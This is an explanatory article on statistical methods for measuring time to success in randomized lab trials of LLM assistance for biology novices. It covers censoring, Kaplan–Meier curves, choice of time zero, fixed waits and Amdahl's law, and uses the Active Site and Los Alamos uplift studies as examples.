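# Measuring time to success in laboratory trials of AI assistance: fixed waits, repeated attempts and participants who never succeed

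## What these trials measure and why completion time is hard to define

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without AI help and measures what the help adds, which is called uplift. In the biology version, the participants are novices, divided into two groups called arms. Both arms get internet access, a real laboratory and a practical task, such as keeping human cells alive or putting a piece of DNA into bacteria. One arm also gets a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers count who succeeds and may also record time to success, which runs from a stated starting point to the first result that meets the task's success criterion. This time is easy to record for someone who finishes, but it is much harder to compare between arms, mostly because biology experiments involve fixed waits and repeated attempts and because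 many novices never finish.

### Why researchers use harmless stand-ins

Concern about misuse motivates most of this work. AI developers want to know whether their models could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents measuring this risk as part of responsible development. Until recently, developers relied on written tests, which were reassuring while models did worse than experts, but models no longer do worse. A co-author of the largest trial, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. LLMs also help novices on such tests. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that novices with LLMs scored 28% on a set of hard virology questions on which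 leading experts averaged 22%.

An AI model that scores well on an exam may still be of little help to someone with no laboratory experience. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* says that developers' evaluations in general arguably miss the physical bottlenecks that make sceptics doubtful, and that answering the sceptics probably requires studies of people doing physical work.

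Nobody can responsibly ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so the trials use benign procedures that draw on similar skills. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which novices put a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) into *E. coli* bacteria so that the bacteria would make proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Their first criterion for a good task is safety, meaning that it should involve no hazardous material and no likely mistake should create any. They also want the task to resemble something a plausible attacker would have to do. This requirement is in tension with safety, but it matters because the trial provides little evidence about risk if the skills don't transfer to the dangerous procedure.

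Forecasters seem to think that results from these trials bear on real-world risk. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and domain experts to imagine a future trial in which 25% of the LLM arm and 5% of the internet arm completed the core tasks. Under that assumption, the median forecast probability of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. These forecasts are judgments and don't measure outbreak risk, but they show how people expect to use the results.

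### Why speed matters beside the success rate

A final success rate depends on when the trial ends. In the Los Alamos pilot, one of five people in the internet arm and three of five in the AI arm completed all three days of the procedure on the first attempt. The researchers then let those who had failed try again, with brief guidance from an expert, which raised the totals to three of five in the internet arm and four of five in the AI arm. Ten people are too few to show how much the AI helped, but the gap between the arms was 40 percentage points after the first attempt and 20 after the second. An analyst who knows when each success occurred can report the gap at both points.

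Budget and logistics also largely determine the length of a trial, whereas a real actor's deadline depends on money, patience or fear of discovery. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that for a lone actor with few resources the right outcome to measure could be success or failure after a given time, and they list time to complete a task among the outcomes that depend little on an observer's opinion. Readers will extrapolate beyond the length of the trial anyway. Most respondents in the survey by Parry and colleagues thought that success at the core tasks over eight weeks would go along with success at a full virus protocol over several months. Readers can extrapolate with less guesswork if they know whether successes were still occurring in the last week or had stopped in the fourth.

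Measuring time to success is most useful when a fair share of participants in both arms succeed and the open question is how soon. It does not solve the problem of a task that almost nobody completes, because a handful of success times provides little information.

### The Active Site trial

Most evidence on time to success in this setting comes from one study. Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June 26 to August 22, 2025, and METR puts its cost at $1.9 million. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the design and results.

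The trial enrolled 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using LLMs. An independent statistician then randomized 76 people to the internet arm and 77 to the LLM arm. Participants in the LLM arm could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week over eight weeks, for a total of 156 hours. Participants could not study the tasks between sessions.

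The staff gave participants, who had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, a high-level objective for each task but no protocol. Participants could attempt each task as often as they liked and work on several in parallel. Software blocked LLMs in the internet arm, and email, chat and forum posting in both arms. Participants knew which arm they were in, but the staff who assessed their samples did not, because two coordinators collected the samples under coded identities and mixed the arms together first.

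The five tasks together model the route from a known genetic sequence to a virus. Hong and colleagues call cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production the core sequence, and their primary outcome was completing all three.

| Task | What counted as success | What had to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting (warm-up) | A dilution series with error and variation of 5% or less | Nothing |
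| Cell culture | Three consecutive passages at set viability and cell counts | A looser pipetting standard, or ten days of trying |
| Molecular cloning | Two plasmids matching their target sequences, with enough pure DNA | The same as for cell culture |
| Virus production | A non-pathogenic virus above a set concentration | Success in cell culture |
| RNA quantification | A valid calibration curve, and an unknown sample measured to within a factor of two | Release of the task at session 23 |

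Four people in the LLM arm (5.2%) and five in the internet arm (6.6%) completed the core sequence, so the primary outcome showed no sign of uplift. The LLM arm did finish sooner in cell culture. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models in August, during the trial, and the LLM arm received them, so a participant who succeeded in July had older models than one who succeeded in the final week. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the trial's 2025 models had made consequential errors that 2026 models no longer make.

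### A task made largely of waiting

Cell culture shows the timing problem most clearly. Participants thawed a frozen stock of human kidney cells and had to keep them growing through three passages. A passage means detaching the cells from their growth surface and moving some to a fresh one so they have room to multiply. At each passage, participants submitted a sample, and an automated counter measured its cell count and viability, the share of cells that were alive. The first passage required 500,000 cells and 70% viability. The second required 2 million cells and the third 4 million, both with at least 85% viability.

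The hands-on part of a passage is short compared with the growth that follows it. If the cells needed three days to recover and multiply before each passage (an invented figure), nobody could succeed before day nine, whatever advice they had. Because the three passages must be consecutive, a participant whose only culture dies just before the third has to start again from a frozen vial and wait through all the growth again.

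### What stands in the way of a simple average

Some waits in these tasks are fixed, such as the time cells take to divide, and participants cannot shorten them by working faster. In the Los Alamos pilot, the first two days generally ended with an overnight incubation, and participants had to check for growth the next morning to learn whether the day's work had succeeded. In the cloning task of the Active Site trial, an outside company sequenced the plasmids and returned the results within 24 hours. Good advice can prevent wasted waits but cannot shorten necessary ones, so two arms that differ a lot in skill may differ much less in total days. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, describes a similar pattern among working scientists. In a survey of 637 scientists recruited through online panels, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the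 past two years towards later stages such as physical experiments and data collection.

Participants also repeat attempts. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* counts failed experiments as part of everyday laboratory work, and novices presumably have the most. A participant's time to success then includes several attempts, each with its own waits, plus the time spent working out what went wrong. Assistance could shorten that total by making each attempt quicker or by reducing the number of attempts, and a single completion time doesn't separate these effects. Reducing the number of attempts should matter more for a task like cell culture, because each avoided failure saves days of growth, while quicker reading and planning saves hours.

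Some participants have no completion time because they never succeeded. Cell culture was the core task completed most often, yet 24 of the 77 people in the LLM arm and 34 of the 76 in the internet arm never completed it. Only 12 of the 77 in the LLM arm succeeded in molecular cloning. Rodriguez and colleagues observe that some of the others gave up on the task and some were still trying when the eight weeks ran out. Others had left the trial. An average over the finishers alone leaves all of these people out. It can even rise when help works, if the help allows slower participants to succeed late when they would otherwise not have succeeded at all. Entering the last day of the trial as everyone else's completion time is no better if the analyst reads the result as an average time to success, because it treats people who never finished as though they had finished on that day.

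### Events, censoring and the Kaplan–Meier curve

Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same problem, since many patients are still alive when a study closes. Their methods, known as survival analysis, analyze the time until a defined event. In an uplift trial, the event is the first result that meets the success criterion, so lowering the criterion can only add events or move them earlier. Hong and colleagues lowered the virus concentration required in the virus production task fivefold after the study, but before anyone had unblinded the data, because participants had received too little plasmid to reach the original concentration.

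A participant is censored at a given time if she is known not to have succeeded by then and it is unknown what would have happened later. Someone who quits on day 15 is censored on that day, and someone who is still trying when the trial closes is censored on its last day. In both cases, an analysis can use the number of days that passed without success, without making up an eventual outcome.

In an invented example, a trial has five participants and ends on day 50. One participant succeeds on day 10, one drops out on day 15 without success, and one succeeds on day 20. The other two have still not succeeded when the trial ends.

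| Day | Still under observation without success | What happens | Share who succeed that day | Estimated share without success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | One success | 1/5 | 0.80 |
| 15 | 4 | One dropout | 0 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 3 | One success | 1/3 | 0.533 |
| 50 | 2 | Trial ends | 0 | 0.533 |

The fourth column is a day-by-day version of the hazard, which is the rate of success at a given time among those who have not yet succeeded. On day 20 the denominator is three, because one person has already succeeded and another has left. In the cell culture task, the hazard of success is zero in both arms until the cells could have gone through three passages.

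The last column is the Kaplan–Meier curve, an estimate of the share who have not yet succeeded at each time. It starts at 1, and at every success the analyst multiplies it by the share of those still under observation who did not succeed that day:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

In this formula $t_i$ are the days on which someone succeeds, $d_i$ is the number of successes on day $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of people still under observation without success just before it. The curve falls to 1 − 1/5 = 0.80 after day 10 and to 0.80 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.533 after day 20, then stays there to the end. The estimated share who succeed by day 50 is therefore 46.7%. Papers often plot this rising share instead of the falling one, as Hong and colleagues do.

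Two of the five people succeeded, so the success rate is 40% if the dropout counts as a failure. The Kaplan–Meier figure is higher because each person starts with 20% of the total weight, and when the dropout leaves, her 20% is split equally among the three who remain. The person who succeeds on day 20 then counts for 26.7%, and adding the 20% from the earlier success gives 46.7%. This calculation assumes that the dropout would have fared like those who stayed. If she left because her cultures kept dying, it overstates her chance of success, and 40% is probably closer to the truth. Hong and colleagues count people who left as failures in the success rates but as censored in the analysis of time, so the final height of a time curve may differ from the success rate reported for the same task.

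## Setting the start, the end and the unit of the clock

Every time on a Kaplan–Meier curve is measured from time zero, when the participant's clock starts. In a short supervised test, researchers can use a stopwatch. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) describes an experiment with design software in which a moderator started a timer at the participant's instruction and stopped it after verifying that the finished design matched a reference image. A laboratory task that lasts for weeks has no such obvious start or end, because participants may wait for the task to open, read for days before touching a pipette, and then wait again while someone tests their sample.

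The question a trial answers depends on when its clock starts, what stops it and what unit it counts in. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term, partly because the word does not specify the estimand, the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate. "Time to success" does not specify it either until the researchers state all three choices.

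### Four possible starting points

Researchers can start the clock at randomization, when staff release the task, when the participant becomes eligible to attempt it, or when she takes her first bench step. In an invented example, a participant is randomized on day 0 and staff release the task on day 14. She passes a prerequisite task on day 24, starts bench work on day 27 and succeeds on day 38.

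| Clock starts at | Her time to success | What the time includes | Who has no time zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization (day 0) | 38 days | The wait for release, the prerequisite, planning, bench work | Nobody |
| Release (day 14) | 24 days | The rest of the prerequisite, planning, bench work | Anyone who left before release |
| Eligibility (day 24) | 14 days | Planning, bench work | Anyone who never passed the prerequisite |
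| First bench step (day 27) | 11 days | Bench work and the waits within it | Anyone who never started |

If staff release the task to everyone on the same date, starting the clock at release instead of randomization shortens everyone's time by the same number of days. The gap between the arms stays the same in days, but the percentage difference changes. Suppose the arms average 24 and 30 days from release, so that one takes 20% less time. Counted from randomization, the same people average 38 and 44 days, and the difference is only 14%.

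If the clock starts at randomization, nobody can drop out of the analysis before it starts. Hong and colleagues report that two people in the LLM arm of the Active Site trial withdrew within 48 hours without ever using the models. If the clock instead started when a task was released two weeks later, their last day under observation would come before time zero, and statistical software may drop them without warning. An analyst who counts from release should at least report how many people had already left each arm.

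Starting the clock at the first bench step excludes days of reading that have little to do with manual skill, but it also excludes planning, which AI may shorten. In the cloning task, the LLM arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet arm, although the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates. A clock that started at the bench would miss this difference. It could also make AI look less helpful than it is, if people with an LLM went to the bench early and corrected their plans there, while people without one did their planning before the clock started.

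Participants who never begin are a further problem for starting the clock at the first bench step. A larger share of the LLM arm started the tasks, so leaving out the non-starters would remove more people from the internet arm, probably including many who were struggling. The first bench step is a poor time zero for the main comparison, but it is still worth recording because it lets an analyst separate planning from the work that follows.

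### Tasks that open only after another task

When participants must complete one task before attempting another, as with cell culture and virus production in the Active Site trial, the fairest time to start the clock for the second task is probably the day each participant becomes eligible for it. It seems odd to count the weeks someone spent on cell culture as part of her time on virus production.

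Participants who qualify for the second task are a selected group, and AI may change who is in it. In a hypothetical trial, each arm has 40 quick learners and 60 slow learners. AI helps half of the slow learners qualify for the second task but doesn't help with the task itself. Among those who qualify, 50% of quick learners and 10% of slow learners succeed at the second task.

| | Internet arm | AI arm |
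|---|---|---|
| Quick learners who pass the gate | 40 | 40 |
| Slow learners who pass the gate | 0 | 30 |
| Successes at the second task | 20 | 23 |
| Success rate among those who passed the gate | 50% | 33% |
| Success rate among all 100 | 20% | 23% |

AI enabled three more people to succeed, but it looks harmful because the success rate among eligible participants was lower in the AI arm. The rate fell only because that arm's eligible group includes slow learners whose counterparts in the internet arm never became eligible. Randomization made the two groups of 100 comparable, but not the groups of 40 and 70 who passed. This also distorts comparisons of speed if slow learners take longer on the second task.

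Delayed entry, or left truncation, solves only part of this problem. The analyst keeps one clock for everybody but adds each participant to the Kaplan–Meier denominator only from the day she becomes eligible. Someone who passes the gate on day 24 is absent from the denominator on day 20, when she could not have succeeded. This gives a sensible hazard for people who are able to attempt the task. It still leaves out those who never became eligible, so the analysis compares 40 people in one arm with 70 people of a different sort in the other.

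Counting everyone's time from release keeps the randomized comparison. It measures the effect of having AI on how soon people complete virus production, including any help they got with cell culture on the way. This is often the more useful measure for questions about risk, because a real actor would have to do both tasks, but it cannot show whether AI helps with virus production itself.

The Active Site results show how much the choice can matter. The published success rates imply that 14 of the 77 people in the LLM arm (18%) and 9 of the 76 in the internet arm (12%) succeeded in virus production. Only people who had passed cell culture were eligible for that task, 53 in the LLM arm and 42 in the internet arm, and their success rates were 26% and 21%. The LLM arm's rate is about 1.5 times the internet arm's when everyone counts and about 1.2 times when only the eligible do. Neither difference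 is statistically clear, and Hong and colleagues warn that prerequisites, participants' choices and release dates prevent the effect on individual tasks from being cleanly isolated.

### Which start the Active Site trial used

Hong and colleagues do not define time zero in their description of the statistical analysis, but their horizons strongly suggest that each clock started when its task was released. A horizon is the last moment up to which an analysis counts success. The horizons are about 53 days for pipetting and cell culture, 44 for cloning, 39 for virus production and 23 for RNA quantification, which opened at session 23 of 39. Tasks that opened later have shorter horizons. Readers can check the start time in the public analysis plan and code.

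If this inference is right, the clock for virus production was running while many people could not yet start the task. The horizons imply that virus production opened about 14 days after cell culture. By the paper's estimates, half of the LLM arm had completed cell culture after 31 days and half of the internet arm after 45. At those points, about 17 and 31 of the 39 days for virus production had passed, leaving participants at the midpoints of the LLM and internet arms about 22 and 8 days, respectively, to produce virus.

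Participants also had to pass a gate, the pipetting task, before starting cell culture. The two tasks have the same horizon, so time to success in cell culture probably includes the time spent passing that gate. The median time to full success in pipetting was 2.0 days in the LLM arm and 3.1 days in the internet arm, so some of the LLM arm's lead in cell culture may come from pipetting. The effect is probably small, because the gate was easier to pass than the standard for full success.

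A designer who wants to isolate one task can open it to all participants on a fixed date. The Active Site trial partly did this by letting people past the pipetting gate after ten days of trying. For virus production, staff could give every participant a healthy culture on that date, even if their own had died. Everyone randomized would then become eligible at the same time, so the arms would no longer differ in who was allowed to try, though participants would still have had different amounts of practice.

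### When the clock stops

The clock could stop when the participant takes a successful sample, when she submits it or when the result comes back. The date she takes it comes from her own notes, which staff usually cannot verify. The result date depends partly on when staff assess the sample. In the Active Site trial, they assessed samples in batches to protect the blinding.

The best general rule is to date success to when the participant submitted the sample that later passes. Two participants who submit good samples on Monday then count as equally fast, even if the assessors test one on Tuesday and the other on Thursday. A sample submitted in the last session of the trial also counts, even if its result arrives the following week. If a criterion has several parts, such as three consecutive passages, success dates from the submission that completes the set.

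Assay delay still affects participants whose samples fail. Someone who learns of a failure on Thursday instead of Tuesday starts again two days later, which may delay her eventual success by two days or more. Staff should therefore keep the assay turnaround the same in both arms and record the result date as well as the submission date.

The clock should include the wait for tests that participants need to complete the task, but not for confirmatory tests that only the assessors need. In the cloning task, participants could send up to four clones per plasmid for sequencing each day, and they needed the results to decide what to submit for official assessment. That wait should count because a real actor would also need to know whether the DNA was right.

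Successes can't be dated by submission time when staff check for them on a fixed schedule. If staff inspect plates every morning and first see colonies on Wednesday, the colonies appeared sometime between Tuesday's inspection and Wednesday's. Statisticians call such a time interval-censored, meaning that the event is known only to have happened between two known times.

How late a success is recorded depends on how often staff check for it. The recorded date is on average about half a day late with daily checks, which hardly matters in a task that takes a month, and about three and a half days late with weekly checks. If staff checked one arm daily and the other weekly, the first would seem three days faster even if the cultures grew identically, so both arms need the same schedule. The trial should record both the last check without success and the first check with it, so that an analyst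 can use a version of the Kaplan–Meier estimate that accepts intervals. When checks are frequent and identical in both arms, the date of the first positive check is usually good enough.

### Days, sessions and bench hours

In a trial report, "day" can mean a calendar day or a session. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a "39 day study" that began on June 26, 2025, and gives August 7, when GPT-5 was released, as day 28. August 7 is 42 calendar days after June 26, so these "days" must be sessions. Counting back five sessions a week, with July 4 as a holiday, puts the first session on Monday, June 30. That is 53 calendar days before the last session on August 22, which matches the longest horizons in the paper. The horizons and their average times must therefore be in calendar days. A reader who confused the two units would misplace the release of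 GPT-5 by ten days on the trial's time curves.

Calendar days are usually the best main unit. They include the nights and weekends when cells grow, and they come closest to how long a real project would take. But they depend on the trial's opening hours. Someone working alone could come in on Saturday or stay until midnight, so a trial with four-hour sessions may overstate the calendar time that person would need.

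Counting sessions excludes weekends but distorts growth times. If cells always need three days to grow (an invented figure), a culture started on Friday is ready one session later, on Monday, while one started on Tuesday is ready three sessions later, on Friday. Sessions are a reasonable unit for tasks without long waits, such as pipetting practice.

Bench hours measure effort. Participants in the Active Site trial attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, or at most 148 of the 156 scheduled hours. Hours of attendance also differ from hours on a given task, because a participant may split a session between cell culture and cloning. Measuring hands-on time, meaning time spent planning or working at the bench, excluding fixed waits, requires a log of which task each participant was working on. Hands-on time is a useful second measure, especially where growth makes up most of the calendar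 time.

### How a timetable turns minutes into days

When time is measured in calendar time, a small delay can also become a large one, because a participant can use her material only when the laboratory is open. In a hypothetical trial, sessions run from 8:00 to 12:00 on weekdays, and one step needs a wait of 26 hours.

| Wait begins | Material is ready | Participant can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | Tuesday 11:00 | Tuesday 11:00 |
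| Monday 10:30 | Tuesday 12:30 | Wednesday 8:00 |
| Monday 11:45 | Tuesday 13:45 | Wednesday 8:00 |
| Thursday 9:00 | Friday 11:00 | Friday 11:00 |
| Thursday 10:30 | Friday 12:30 | Monday 8:00 |

The timetable in effect sets a 10:00 deadline for starting the wait. On Monday, starting 90 minutes later and missing the deadline delays a participant's next step by 21 hours. On Thursday, the delay is 69 hours because the weekend intervenes. A participant who starts at 11:45 on Monday can continue at the same time as one who starts at 10:30, since both have missed the deadline. Help that lets people meet the deadline therefore appears to save most of a day or more, while help that saves an hour entirely before or after it shortens the total time by an hour or not at all.

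So a one-day difference between arms may not mean that anyone worked a day faster. Some of this rounding averages out over many participants and steps, but it may not in a small trial or when most people reach the same step at about the same hour. The timetable also affects the minimum completion time, which is the shortest time in which a flawless first attempt could meet the criterion.

Both arms should have the same opening hours and the same mix of morning and afternoon places. The Active Site trial had a morning session from 8:00 to 12:00 and an afternoon session from 1:00 to 5:00. The statistician randomized people separately within each session. Hong and colleagues did this for reasons of space, but it also kept the arms balanced across the two timetables. Staff can reduce the rounding further by carrying out simple end-of-wait steps, such as moving a plate from an incubator to a refrigerator,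 at a time the participant specifies. The participant should write the instruction, since knowing when to stop a step is part of the skill.

### Working on several tasks at once

Long waits encourage people to work on something else in the meantime, and the Active Site trial allowed this. Working this way is realistic and makes good use of the laboratory, but the time for one task then depends on what else a participant is doing.

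Suppose that two tasks each need two full sessions of work and no waiting. A participant who does them one after the other completes the first task in session 2 and the second in session 4. If she alternates between them, she completes the first in session 3 and the second in session 4. Alternating makes her time for the first task 50% longer, although she works just as fast and finishes both by session 4 either way. An LLM that advised people to start a slow task early could likewise make them look slower at any task they put aside to do so.

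Hong and colleagues therefore interpret their completion times as a proxy for the efficiency of the whole workflow, not as a direct measure of speed on each task. Success at one task can also leave less time for another. More people in the LLM arm passed cell culture, so more of them could start virus production, which may have taken hours away from cloning. The published results do not show whether this happened.

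If the question is about speed at one task, the cleanest design gives participants only that task. If it is about a whole project, the time to complete all the tasks depends less on the order in which people work, but this measure requires enough people to finish, and too few did in the Active Site trial. In such a trial, times for individual tasks are still worth reporting, along with a log of how participants divided their hours.

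## Separating unavoidable waiting from time that help can shorten

A log of participants' hours also shows how much of each attempt was work and how much was waiting. AI can't shorten the fixed waits, but much of the waiting in a novice's time to success comes from failed attempts that better advice could have prevented. Removing all the waiting from every participant's time would therefore be a mistake.

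### A ceiling on the speed of one attempt

Suppose, for illustration, that one attempt takes one day of hands-on time, *h*, followed by a fixed wait, *w*, of two days. An LLM that halves the hands-on time shortens the attempt from 3 days to 2.5, making it only 1.2 times as fast. Even with no hands-on time, the attempt would still take two days, so reducing *h* can't make it more than 1.5 times as fast.

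Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument in 1967 to show how much a faster component could speed up a computer. If help makes a share *p* of the total time *s* times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

In the example, *p* is 1/3 and *s* is 2, so *S* is 1.2. As *s* grows without limit, *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*), or 1.5.

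By the same arithmetic, slow assistance does limited harm. According to Romero-Severson and colleagues, users of OpenAI's o1 model in the Los Alamos pilot complained that its answers were often too detailed and that reading them slowed the experiments down. If the extra reading took half a day per attempt, the attempt above would last 3.5 days instead of 3. A failed attempt that runs to the end takes three days, so an assistant that slows every attempt could still save time overall if it prevents enough failures.

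### How clinical laboratories measure work and waiting

Clinical laboratories already measure these two kinds of time separately, because technicians' hours cost money and doctors are waiting for the result. *A side-by-side comparison of the new VITEK MS PRIME*, which compares two instruments for identifying bacteria, used a stopwatch to record both hands-on time and turnaround time for the same samples. It defined hands-on time as the part of the process in which technicians are actively involved. The turnaround time for preparing the samples also included the time a chemical coating took to dry.

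Hands-on time can be a small fraction of total elapsed time. *Clinical Validation of the Onclarity Assay After Assay Migration* gives timings for an automated instrument used in cervical cancer screening. Staff spent an average of 39 minutes starting it, left it alone for 7 hours and 2 minutes, and then spent another 19 minutes unloading and reloading it. Hands-on time made up 58 minutes of the eight-hour cycle, or 12%. By Amdahl's law, eliminating all of that work would make the cycle only 1.14 times as fast.

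An uplift trial could find that AI halves the hands-on time a task requires but hardly changes the completion date. That would still matter, because someone with a job or several experiments running may find hours of work harder to spare than days of waiting. Staff can't time every session in a trial with 150 novices, but participants could record when each culture enters and leaves the incubator, and staff could time a small sample of sessions to check those records.

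### Waits that only look fixed

Some of the time that samples spend in an incubator is due to habit or scheduling and is not fixed. *Detection of MRSA in nasal swabs* describes a hospital laboratory that screened swabs for MRSA, a bacterium resistant to common antibiotics. Staff used to read the plates on two consecutive days and postponed any reading that fell on a weekend or public holiday. In 2016 the laboratory automated the work, cut incubation to 20 hours and began reading plates seven days a week. The median time to a negative report fell from 48 hours 28 minutes in 2015 to 23 hours 58 minutes in 2016. This was a before-and-after comparison in which several things changed together, but bacterial growth presumably didn't depend on the day of the week, and at least half of the original wait was avoidable.

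Standard incubation times can also be longer than necessary. Glover, Demarest and colleagues (2026) found in *Optimization of culture read times using full microbiology laboratory automation* that an automated laboratory could read cultures from a range of specimens as early as 16 hours and finalize them by 36 hours without losing accuracy compared with conventional incubation.

The fixed wait in an uplift trial is the shortest wait that would have worked, which may be much less than the time a participant's plate spent in the incubator. If she leaves the plate for three days when one would have been enough, she has wasted two days. If an LLM's advice to look sooner saves those two days, they should count as a benefit of the LLM.

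Other waits are fixed only because of how the organizers run the trial. *Impact of Total Laboratory Automation on Turnaround Times for Urine Cultures* lists four influences on how quickly a laboratory reports culture results: how fast the microbes grow, how specimens move through the laboratory, when it is open and how it organizes its staff. Only the first is biological, but trial participants can't change the other three either, so those also count as fixed for them. Someone working alone could change some of them.

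### The minimum completion time

The minimum completion time, *F*, is how long a flawless first attempt takes by the fastest permitted method. It includes the necessary waits and the hands-on time that even an expert needs. It also depends on when the clock starts: if that is when a task opens, but participants must first pass another task, *F* includes the shortest possible time to pass that earlier task.

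In an invented example, everyone finishes, the internet arm takes 30 days on average, the LLM arm takes 24, and the unavoidable wait, *F*, is 12. Subtracting *F* from both averages leaves 18 and 12 days.

| | Internet arm | LLM arm | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full time | 30 days | 24 days | 6 days | 0.80 |
| Time beyond *F* | 18 days | 12 days | 6 days | 0.67 |

Both ratios are correct. Help made the project 20% shorter, which is what matters to someone with a deadline. It also removed a third of the time that could be removed, which is a better measure of how good the help was.

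The second ratio is also better for comparing tasks. Suppose the same LLM cuts the average for another task from 20 days to 14, and *F* is only 2 days. The ratio of full times is 0.70, which makes the help look more effective than in the first task. But in both tasks the LLM removes 6 of 18 avoidable days.

Amdahl's law relates the overall speed-up to the speed-up of the avoidable part. In the first task, 18/30, or 0.6, of the internet arm's time was avoidable, and help made that part 18/12 = 1.5 times as fast. The law gives an overall speed-up of 1/(0.4 + 0.6/1.5) = 1.25, which matches 30/24. The overall speed-up can't exceed 30/12 = 2.5, because even perfect help couldn't bring the average below *F*.

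### What subtracting a constant changes

Subtracting the same fixed wait *F* from everyone's time is equivalent to starting every clock *F* days later. It doesn't change the difference between the arms' average times, *A* and *B*, because (*A* − *F*) − (*B* − *F*) = *A* − *B*.

Medians behave in the same way. Subtracting 12 days from everyone's time keeps participants in the same order, so the Kaplan–Meier curve keeps its shape and shifts 12 days to the left. If it fell to one half on day 31, it now does so on day 19. Both arms' medians fall by 12 days, but an arm that had no median because fewer than half its participants succeeded still has none.

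The restricted mean is the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve up to the horizon τ. Nobody can succeed before *F*, so the curve stays at 1 until then, which contributes *F* days to the area in both arms. Subtracting *F* from every time removes this contribution and leaves the difference between arms unchanged, provided the horizon also moves from τ to τ − *F*.

Forgetting to move the horizon can create a false difference between the arms. Suppose a trial ends on day 60, *F* is 12 days, and 50% of the internet arm and 70% of the LLM arm finish. If an analyst subtracts 12 days from the finishers' times but leaves everyone else at 60, the internet arm's average falls by 6 days and the LLM arm's by 8.4, which shifts the comparison 2.4 days in the LLM arm's favor.

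Subtracting *F* from every time doesn't change the results of the log-rank test or the Cox model, two standard ways to compare hazards between arms. For each day on which someone succeeds, the log-rank test compares the number of successes in each arm with the number expected if both arms had the same hazard. This calculation requires only who succeeded that day and who was still under observation without success. In the five-person example used earlier to introduce the Kaplan–Meier curve, the successes came on days 10 and 20, with five and three people under observation. If *F* is 8, the successes move to days 2 and 12, but the numbers under observation are still five and three.

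The Cox model estimates the ratio between the arms' hazards by maximizing a formula called the partial likelihood. With $x$ equal to 1 for participants in the LLM arm and 0 for those in the internet arm, it is

$$L(\beta) = \prod_{i}\frac{e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_{j \in R(t_i)} e^{\beta x_j}}$$

The product runs over the participants who succeeded, $R(t_i)$ is the group still under observation without success just before participant $i$ succeeded, and $e^{\beta}$ is the hazard ratio. The times affect this formula only by determining who belongs to each group, and subtracting *F* from everyone's time does not change the groups.

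*Survival model construction guided by fit and predictive strength* (2014) points out more generally that any increasing transformation of the times leaves the Cox estimate unchanged, as long as censored participants keep their places between the successes. *Efficient Bayesian Inference in the Cox Model via Rank-Ordered Likelihood* (2026) notes that the formula assumes no two events happen at the same time, and that analysts commonly use approximations when rounding produces ties. These approximations give the same answer after the shift, because two people who succeeded on the same day are still tied.

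Ratios of times do change, and so do the results of models in which help multiplies the time. *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022) describes the Cox model as a linear model on an unknown, transformed time scale. The transformation can absorb a fixed shift in everyone's time. An accelerated failure time model instead assumes that help stretches or compresses time by a constant factor, so its results depend on when timing starts. Suppose the estimated factor for LLM help is 0.8. The model then predicts that a quick participant who would have taken 13 days alone will take 10.4 days with help, which is impossible if *F* is 12. Fitting the model to the time beyond *F* avoids this problem.

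| Statistic | Effect of subtracting *F* from every time |
|---|---|
| Difference in means or medians | None |
| Difference in restricted means | None, if the horizon also moves |
| Log-rank test, Cox hazard ratio | None |
| Ratio of means, medians or restricted means | Moves further from 1 |
| Factor in an accelerated failure time model | Changes |

Subtracting *F* gives a negative time for a participant who drops out before *F*. Excluding her does not affect the curves or the Cox estimate, because she left before anyone could succeed, but she still belongs in the denominator of the success rate.

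### Why to subtract F only once

Subtracting every fixed wait and comparing only hands-on time leaves out the extra waiting caused by failed attempts. Suppose one participant succeeds at her first attempt, after 2 days of work and 8 days of waiting, and another succeeds at his third, after 6 days of work and 24 days of waiting (invented figures). Their hands-on times differ by only 4 days, although the second participant took 20 days longer to succeed.

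| | First participant | Second participant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 10 days | 30 days | 20 days |
| After removing all waits | 2 days | 6 days | 4 days |
| After subtracting *F* = 10 once | 0 days | 20 days | 20 days |

The second participant's two failed attempts took 20 days, 16 of which were spent waiting. Each wait was unavoidable once its attempt had begun, but good advice at the start would have prevented both failures, saving him the waiting as well as the work. An analysis that removes every wait therefore leaves out much of the effect it is meant to measure.

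Hands-on time alone is still useful here because it shows that the second participant did three times as much work. Calendar time also tripled, because every attempt had the same mix of work and waiting. The two ratios differ when attempts fail partway through. If a culture dies near the end of an eight-day wait, the failure adds a lot of calendar time but little work.

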